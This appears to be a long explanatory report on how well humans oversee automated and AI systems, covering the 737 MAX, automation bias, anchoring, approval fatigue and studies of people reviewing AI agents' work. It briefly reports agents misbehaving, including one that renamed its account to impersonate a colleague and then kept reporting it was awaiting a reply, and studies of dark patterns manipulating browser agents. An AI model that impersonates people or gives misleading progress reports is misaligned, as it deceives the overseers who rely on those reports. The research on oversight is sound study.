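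The failure also looked different from the emergency pilots had learned. Boeing expected crews to recognise continuous movement of the stabiliser as a "runaway stabiliser". MCAS moved it for up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilots countered it, and started again about five seconds later. On the first flight that crashed, this happened more than twenty times in six minutes, so the crew never had more than a few seconds before they had to correct it again.

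Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly also made a simple automatic check seem unnecessary. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee's full report, says that Boeing, based on its assessment of how pilots would react, did not rate MCAS as hazardous enough to need redundant features such as a second sensor. The aircraft already had two of these sensors, and their readings differed by about 20 degrees on one of the flights that crashed and 59 degrees on the other. Software that compared the readings could have caught the fault before any pilot had to react.

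### Which actions leave time to think

The time a reviewer needs to understand an unfamiliar problem is especially hard to predict. For the 737 MAX, the figures range from an assumed four seconds to a measured three minutes and 40 seconds, and the crews that crashed never succeeded. If a designer allows only as much time as an average reviewer or a prepared expert needs, many real reviewers will act too late.

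If waiting does little harm, as with most of the hospital's orders, the pharmacist can take her time and approve each action in advance. If an action is urgent but reversible, the agent can go ahead while she reviews it. She has the afternoon, for example, to review an order that the wholesaler will cancel free of charge until six in the evening. When an action is fast and irreversible, and delay is dangerous, no deadline will work for a human reviewer. The protection then has to come from the design, such as a second sensor or a fixed limit on what the system can do alone. The NTSB notes that experts generally want aircraft systems designed to limit the consequences of any human error.

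Designers can sometimes move an action out of that last group by giving the system a safe holding state, one in which it can wait for a known period without serious harm. The crew that flew the day before the first crash found such a state. The captain flipped two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, then turned the power back on to see what would happen. The problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Once the aircraft was stable, they had time to experiment, which is how people diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

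A holding state can also come too late. The crew of the second aircraft that crashed appear to have used the same switches, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up. According to Aviation Week, the load on the tail made the manual wheel hard to turn, and the crew switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

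For the hospital, the holding state is the stock on its shelves. The pharmacist can hold an order for as long as the stock lasts, less the time a replacement takes to arrive:

time to decide = stock / daily use − delivery time

The reviewer has 40 vials of insulin, enough for four days at 10 a day. Another wholesaler would take two days to deliver, so she has two days to find out whether the usual one is flooded. She can gain more time by ordering a few days' supply from the other wholesaler now and holding the rest of the order.

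But the flood changes these numbers too. If evacuated patients double insulin use, 40 vials last two days, and she has no time to decide. If blocked roads also add a day to the delivery, she is already a day late. The hospital has to calculate the holding time from current insulin use and road conditions, because a limit set in an ordinary week would still allow her two days.

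## Choice biases that change a reviewer's verdict

A pharmacist with two days to investigate an order can still reach the wrong verdict, because people weigh the same evidence differently depending on how it is presented. For example, her verdict can depend on whether she sees the agent's proposal before thinking about the order herself, or on which button is easier to press. Psychologists call a systematic tendency like this a bias.

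Most of these biases shift the reviewer's response threshold, so they move her hit rate and false-alarm rate in the same direction. Aversion to unknown odds can be worse because it can lower the hit rate while raising the false-alarm rate.

| Bias | What sets it off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The AI gives an answer, or raises no alert | Falls | Falls |
| Anchoring | She sees the AI's answer before forming her own | Falls | Falls |
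| Preference for the default | One response takes little or no effort | Falls if the default is approval, rises if it is holding the order | The same |
| Rarity effect | Faults seldom occur | Falls | Falls |
| Aversion to algorithms | She has seen the AI make a mistake | Rises | Rises |
| Aversion to unknown odds | One option has no track record | Falls for faults that look familiar | Rises for sound orders that look new |

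### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite having better evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a simulated flight task, described in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events it did not announce. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the accurate instruments in front of them.

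The pharmacist makes an error of omission if a ward is running out of tetanus vaccine and she doesn't notice because the agent hasn't proposed an order. She makes an error of commission if she approves the insulin order after a colleague tells her the warehouse is flooded.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead professionals too. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly reported that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

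The same paper gives figures for RisCanvi, which assesses how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, but only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that the officials were wrong to agree, because a high rating can be reasonable even if most people who receive it never reoffend. But the officials probably don't know the 18% figure, because the system doesn't display it.

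#### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using an invented medical task. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding whether each picture of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same proportions of dark and light cells.

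In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the ten pictures. Reading beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced this to 13%, while the false-alarm rate stayed below 2%. A third group, who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, misclassified 20%. The paper recommends stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant.

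A more general warning, that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, reduced errors from about 30% to about 17% in the second experiment. In the third, it hardly helped while people had the AI's advice. They misclassified 32% of the critical pictures if they had read the warning and 35% if they hadn't. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4%.

More than 80% of the participants who had the AI's advice said they had noticed errors, and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. But they still followed its advice on many of the pictures where it was wrong.

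A warning can also make people check more without making them decide better. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that overrated two applicants and underrated one. In the first of two tasks, people who had read that such systems make errors opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group (an effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation). They chose an average of 4.4 suitable applicants out of five, not significantly more than the control group's 4.1. In the second task, the warned group did no better than the control group. Scores were high in both groups, so a warning had little room to improve them. The warned group did rate their own decisions more highly.

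#### Accountability

Kupfer and colleagues told another group that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. These participants neither checked significantly more nor chose better applicants.

Earlier results conflict. In flight simulations that the paper cites, making people responsible for their overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. Other research found that people improved when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. If the second finding holds in the hospital, asking the pharmacist to record how she checked the insulin order would help more than telling her she will be held responsible for a shortage. Adding a colleague may not help, since crews in another simulation were as prone to automation bias as people flying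 alone.

Experiencing a failure may affect reviewers more than hearing about one. In several experiments on process control, trainees relied less on an automated aid after seeing it fail. Kupfer and colleagues therefore suggest building deliberate errors into a system and pointing out any that the user misses. A hospital that already plants faults to measure its reviewers could do this with little extra work, but relying less on an AI helps only when the AI is wrong.

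#### Checklists

A checklist is aimed mainly at errors of omission, because it makes the reviewer look at things the AI has not mentioned. The pharmacist might use one to check whether anyone has spoken to the wholesaler today and which medicines the agent has not ordered.

The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery and is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients in eight hospitals after surgical teams adopted a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) reported that when hospitals across Ontario did the same, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant. Surgical teams also use checklists to coordinate, which a lone reviewer doesn't need to do. And like planted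 faults, a checklist covers only problems that somebody has thought of.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or answer one sees and adjust it too little. If the agent proposes 100 vials of insulin and 300 are needed for the flood, the pharmacist may raise the order to 180 and feel that she has corrected it generously. The agent's proposal has still influenced her order, even though she did not defer to it.

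Agudo and colleagues tested whether people can avoid this by judging first. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

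| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 66% | 37% |
| Verdict with the AI's rating on screen was correct | 43% | 34% |

The large difference in the top row is between people who had not yet seen the AI's error and people who had. A reviewer normally gives her final verdict after seeing the AI's proposal, so the bottom row matters more, and the difference there was not statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong rating and only 32 were right afterwards.

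Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating, but about 45% chose "medium", a third option halfway between that rating and the one the witnesses supported. A study that counted only outright acceptance would have missed most of the problem.

In the second experiment, 260 people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine clearer cases, three of which had a wrong AI rating. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's rating and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong rating pulled judgements about ten points towards it, even in cases that people could easily decide alone. Once both groups had the rating on screen, they again did about equally badly, with 31% of one group and 30% of the other right on all three cases.

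Judging first has worked better in other studies. Agudo and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. In a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion followed fewer of its mistakes, though no group avoided them entirely.

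The most likely benefit of having a reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer is a better initial judgement, but this helps little if she then overwrites it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and having a third party settle any disagreement. If the pharmacist writes down her own insulin order first, the hospital could lock it and show a colleague both orders whenever they differ by more than a set amount.

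### Preference for the default

The default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing, or as little as possible. People tend to leave it in place because changing it takes effort and because it looks like a recommendation. In the criminal cases above, a participant could confirm the AI's rating with one click but needed a second step to change it.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied how people use a pre-filled recommendation. They asked 292 people, many of them students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants could request predictions from a statistical model or another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction they received, while the other could change it first.

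People who could not make changes chose the model 66% of the time. Allowing changes raised that share by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in the predictions they submitted, but those predictions were slightly worse. They missed the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for people who could not make changes.

People changed 63% of the pre-filled predictions, so the default influenced them less than one might expect. The experiment had no version with an empty field, so it can't show how many of the remaining 37% people kept because they were already filled in.

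More troublingly, people adjusted predictions that were off by at least 26 percentile points less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64% of the time), and made smaller adjustments when they did. The researchers conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

This may be slightly unfair to the participants. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the model did, and a pupil who did far better than those facts suggested would have surprised anyone. The result applies more to reviewers who have no information the model lacks than to reviewers in general.

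An organisation can also change the default, for example by having orders for critical medicines expire unless someone actively approves them. This prevents harm from faulty orders that nobody reads, but it leaves the ward short when a sound order goes unread. EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone, and to apply safeguards to match.

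### Agreement that suits the reviewer

People follow an AI more readily when its output matches what they already believe. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants were more inclined to agree with an algorithm when it rated Black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk. A reviewer with this tendency misses the errors she would have made herself.

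*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

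About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

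Participants were equally likely to follow either system. A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues puts the figure at 55% of cases. Someone who picked applicants at random would agree with the advice about half the time, so 55% is hardly blind obedience. The problem is that participants rejected fair and unfair advice at the same rate. If rejecting the generic system's advice counts as a hit and rejecting the fair system's advice as a false alarm, the two rates are equal and d′ is zero. (This is a rough measure, because much of the generic system's advice had nothing to do with gender or nationality.)

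Human review did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit these preferences.

Participants also had a reason to follow the unfair system. In the researchers' tests, the generic banking model was correct 92% of the time and the fair one 85%, and participants were paid for picking people who performed well. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. More vigilance would not have helped a reviewer who saw the discrimination but thought her job required her to accept it.

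### Faults that seldom occur

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had participants look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced most of this to a higher threshold for reporting a target, since participants who saw few targets also raised fewer false alarms. Some of the shift makes sense because the best threshold rises as faults become rarer, but a high threshold becomes dangerous if faults suddenly become common. The effect probably also contributes to approval fatigue.

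Wolfe and colleagues report a partial remedy in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). After short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, people missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. The pharmacist could start her shift with a few minutes of practice orders, half of them faulty. She would probably also block sound orders more often afterwards, which is a reasonable tradeoff for critical medicines but not for bandages.

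### Visible mistakes and unknown odds

Some biases make reviewers block too much. Sele and Chugunova describe a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than the alternative. People seem readier to forgive another person's mistakes. Participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes either preferred it or had no preference. This fits the results from Zurich, where participants knew that the model was imperfect but never saw it get anything wrong, and most chose it.

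Aversion depends on the mistakes a reviewer can see, which are not always the serious ones. If the agent orders the wrong size of surgical glove three times in a week, the pharmacist may start to reject its sound orders for antibiotics. The order to the flooded wholesaler looks normal, so it doesn't lower her trust.

Ambiguity aversion, as economists call it, is a preference for options with known odds of success. Most people would rather bet on a draw from a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than from a bag with an unknown mixture of the two, even if they can choose the winning colour. In the flood, the usual wholesaler might have delivered 98% of orders on time for five years, while a new one has no record with the hospital. The pharmacist may approve the order to the usual wholesaler and block the one to the newcomer because only the usual wholesaler's odds feel known, even though its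 98% record dates from before its warehouse flooded.

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that people valued a bet with unknown odds much less than one with known odds when they considered both together. When different people priced each bet separately, most of the difference disappeared. The hospital might therefore have the pharmacist assess a new supplier before she compares its record with the old supplier's. Nobody appears to have tested this with people who review an AI's proposals.

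### Which biases grow in unfamiliar settings

There is little evidence that all these biases get worse in new conditions, and much of it comes from difficult or ambiguous tasks, which are not necessarily new.

Evidence on whether unfamiliarity worsens automation bias is mixed. People rely more on algorithms as a task becomes harder, but Liu and colleagues found that in one of their tasks, people repeated the AI's errors less often on unfamiliar cases. Vicente and Matute come closest to showing that an AI's errors spread to new situations. After the assisted phase of their experiments, they switched off the AI and included a new kind of picture, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells and no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified these pictures in line with its earlier error more often than people who had never used it. In the first two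 experiments, a warning did not significantly change how participants classified them. A pharmacist who has worked with the agent for years might similarly repeat its errors in a flood that is new to both of them, even with the agent switched off, which would make her errors correlate with the agent's.

Anchoring appears in clear cases as well as doubtful ones. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous witness statements from their second experiment and still found anchoring. They think more ambiguity would have made participants accept more wrong ratings, but they did not test this.

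Researchers also presume, but have not shown, that the rarity effect grows with novelty. A reviewer has never seen a new type of fault before, so she should be especially likely to miss it, but Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often people saw targets they already knew. It is equally conjectural that default effects and aversion to algorithms grow with novelty. An AI outside its training data may make more visible mistakes, which would give people more reasons to avoid it, some of them good. Aversion to unknown odds does depend on uncertainty, but the experiments that show this use bets, not reviews.

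### When accepting a mostly correct system is rational

Much of this behaviour may not be bias. If an agent is right 95% of the time and the pharmacist 80%, she should usually accept its answer, but a study that shows her only the agent's mistakes will make doing so look like poor judgment.

The objection is correct for a reviewer who has nothing to add. In a yes-or-no decision where the two make independent errors, let A be the agent's accuracy and h the reviewer's. When they disagree, the probability that the agent is right is:

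A(1 − h) / [A(1 − h) + h(1 − A)]

With A at 0.95 and h at 0.80, the agent is right in 83% of disagreements, so the pharmacist does better by deferring to it. The agent is right in more than half of disagreements whenever A is greater than h. The Zurich participants were in this position and would have done better to submit every prediction unchanged. In the third tissue experiment, by contrast, people working alone misclassified only about 3% of the 60 pictures, while the AI misclassified 17%. Participants could check each picture at a glance, so those who deferred to the AI accepted a less accurate judgement than their own.

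If the flood reduces the agent's accuracy to 60% while the pharmacist stays at 80%, the agent is right in only 27% of their disagreements, and she should trust herself. If the flood also reduces her accuracy to 55%, the agent is right in 55% of their disagreements, so accepting its answer is again the better bet, although both are doing badly. Whether it is rational to accept depends on how accurate each of them currently is on this kind of case.

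The agent's past accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy during the flood, because it was measured under conditions that have ended. Overall accuracy also changes slowly. If the agent got 950 of its last 1,000 orders right and then gets 12 of the first 20 flood orders right, its overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.3%. Counting the flood orders separately gives 60%, though with 20 orders the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Even this separate count is accurate only if the pharmacist knows which orders were wrong. If she can't see any of the eight errors, she will record 20 more successes, and the agent's recorded accuracy will rise to 95.1%.

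## How well people review the actions of AI agents

In most experiments so far, people checked one prediction at a time, such as a price, a diagnosis or a verdict, but an agent takes a series of actions. To arrange emergency insulin, it might read the stock levels, search for wholesalers, compare their delivery times, write to two of them, choose one and draft the order. The pharmacist has to judge all of these steps, although she carried out none of them.

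### Why a chain of actions is harder to check

An error can enter at one step and become visible much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. These figures are rough because an AI model annotated the records and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

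In one example from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only one of those reports would have had no reason to object.

False alarms also add up when a reviewer checks every step separately. Suppose the calm pharmacist from the earlier example, who catches 80% of faults and wrongly blocks 5% of sound actions, reviews an agent that takes 20 steps per order. If her errors are independent, she will interrupt 64% of sound runs at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). To interrupt only 5% of them, she has to reduce her false-alarm rate to about 0.26% per step. If her ability to tell faulty steps from sound ones stays the same, she would then catch only about 38% of faulty steps.

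*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct figure.

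Even the correct figure depended on choices that the task left open. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. In another task, one participant accepted a list with five of six recipes as "probably good enough". Researchers can't calculate a hit rate when people disagree like this about what counts as a fault.

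The reviewer also lacks the understanding that comes from doing the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. One struggled even to change a font size because, in effect, someone else had written the code. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading a stranger's handwriting. An agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the code, so developers feel they have to review everything again.

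### Programmers who checked the code and still missed the fault

Programming is a convenient field for measuring how well people review agents because researchers can define a fault precisely and test whether it has been fixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent fault that they missed in the remaining two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

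They resolved 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the fault.

Most participants did make an effort to check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
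| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two faults without such a targeted check.

The biggest drop came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have noticed immediately that the balance wasn't zero. Similarly, the pharmacist learns little by asking the agent whether it is sure, and needs a check that would give a different result if the warehouse were flooded.

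Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers resolved more faults. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents often does not seem to replace knowing the work they do.

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants resolved the refund fault in 9 of 12 cases. Only 1 of 12 resolved a fault in which the program merged classes held back to back in the same room, although average confidence on that task was 4.1 out of 5. The paper doesn't report how often participants flagged correct code as faulty, so the results can't show how well they told good code from bad.

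#### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 11 later faults came from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

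Fading alertness can't fully explain these numbers. Participants resolved 39% of the silent faults that came before a visible failure. If alertness simply wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance probably explains part of the drop, unless one success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start. Over the whole study, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one. The paper reports that they resolved 40% of silent faults after a visible failure, though the two groups above add up to 13 of 35, or 37%.

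#### After feedback

Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had worked. They had resolved 10 of 36 silent faults before this feedback, and they resolved 18 of 35 after it. Their checks were more often relevant to the task, and they were better at recognising what the results meant, but they did not check more often and their confidence barely changed. Practice may have contributed to the improvement as well as feedback. Some participants had also become suspicious, including one who thought there "might be a trap in the questions".

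Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen people who resolved one silent fault and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a full point higher out of five on the task where they succeeded. In a hospital, asking a pharmacist whether she checked an order more or less thoroughly than usual might therefore be more informative than asking how sure she is. Participants also spent longer on the faults they resolved (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time went into the repair.

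### Shortcuts that working developers use

Participants in a laboratory have nothing else to do, while working developers use agents to save time. Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They read the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
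- They treat code that passes its tests as correct.
- They skim summaries, file changes and the agent's stated reasons for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when the subject is new to them.

Reviewers using the test-based shortcut would have missed every silent fault in the programming experiment. But interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through in practice. The researchers see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because reading everything an agent does would use up much of the time it saves.

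Trusting the agent on new subjects is the most worrying of the four in unfamiliar settings, because people then do the least checking on the subjects they understand least. One developer said that with an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". A reviewer who is new to the subject can be conscientious and still be almost unable to spot faults.

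A third developer gives the same request to two agents and feels more confident when they agree. As with two pharmacists, comparing the agents helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

The developers took shortcuts only on some work. One read and approved every line of code that had to work within a larger system, because colleagues needed to know exactly what it did. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Most developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

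They also put a lot of effort into preparation before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, banned certain actions, agreed a plan with the agent and divided the work into pieces they could test separately. These steps can prevent some faults and limit how much of the work others affect. The pharmacist could similarly have the agent prepare the insulin order separately from the bandages, and forbid it to use any wholesaler that nobody has phoned that day. However, an agent may not follow its instructions, and several developers felt they had little control over what an agent did once it was running.

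### A display that made people surer but no more accurate

If reviewers miss faults because an agent's record is long and tedious, a better summary should help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of the browser agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

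People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows the order of the steps more clearly than how well the agent carried them out. For example, "check stock, compare suppliers, confirm delivery, place order" is a sensible procedure, but an agent can go through those steps and still order from a supplier whose premises are flooded.

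The third study tested a new display that built on the list of requirements. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper reports accuracy, time and confidence, and the counts of caught and rejected answers can be calculated from its averages.

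| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The hit rate was 54% with both displays, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error was larger, though its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

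The tick marks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it. The experiment may also have understated the display's benefits, because participants could open a browser and do the task themselves. Many did, whichever version they used, though participants doubted they would do so in everyday life.

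### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

The agents in the previous experiments made their own mistakes, but on the open web other people may also try to mislead an agent. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, one site had an already ticked box that shared the visitor's data, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping basket.

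Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight by watching recordings they could pause or skip. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper counts the four ties as improvements, for a total of 14.) The average avoidance rate was 85% for supervised runs and 72% for people working alone.

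Operator itself may account for much of the avoidance. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With supervisors, the avoidance rate averaged 98% for those 11 designs and 54% for the five it had asked about. People working alone averaged 33% on the same five. Asking a person therefore seems to have helped, but people still fell for the manipulation almost half the time when the agent depended on them. Each rate comes from only about ten to twelve people.

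Supervisors also noticed manipulation less often, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The paper calls this attentional tunnelling. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the page. The pharmacist faces a similar problem if she sees the wholesaler the agent chose but not the ones it rejected.

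Some supervisors avoided a manipulation without recognising it because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping the agent early is a sensible way to deal with unfamiliar faults, but every website in the experiment contained a dark pattern, so the results can't show how often this approach would stop an agent when nothing was wrong.

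### Approval fatigue and the decline of vigilance

People in these experiments made a handful of judgements, but an agent in use may ask for hundreds. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them sound. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention.

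This is plausible, but much of the evidence about users of AI agents comes from developers describing their own boredom and from companies that sell agents. The approval rates that some companies publish don't settle the question, because approvals also rise when an agent improves. A direct test would plant faults throughout a long session and compare the share that reviewers catch early and late. None of the experiments in this section did that. In the programming study, the share of faults caught rose over six tasks, but six tasks are far too few to tire anyone.

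Researchers have measured related effects in other tasks. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

People can also stop watching an automated system because they have come to trust it. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a flight simulation had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They were probably focusing on the tasks they had to do themselves, which is reasonable as long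 as the automated system works.

Repeated requests may matter more than long hours. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied computer reminders shown to clinicians. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders as they received more per visit, especially repeats for the same patient. The study found no evidence that they became less responsive to a new reminder over time. If this carries over to approvals, the hospital should first remove requests that repeat an earlier one. But the clinicians were ignoring warnings, while a tired pharmacist would be approving orders without checking them properly, and attention may not decline at the same rate in both cases.

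### The irony of automation

A night's sleep can cure fatigue but not the loss of a skill over years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this loss matters for the tasks that automation leaves to people. The operator of an automated plant has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, and automation makes both tasks harder.

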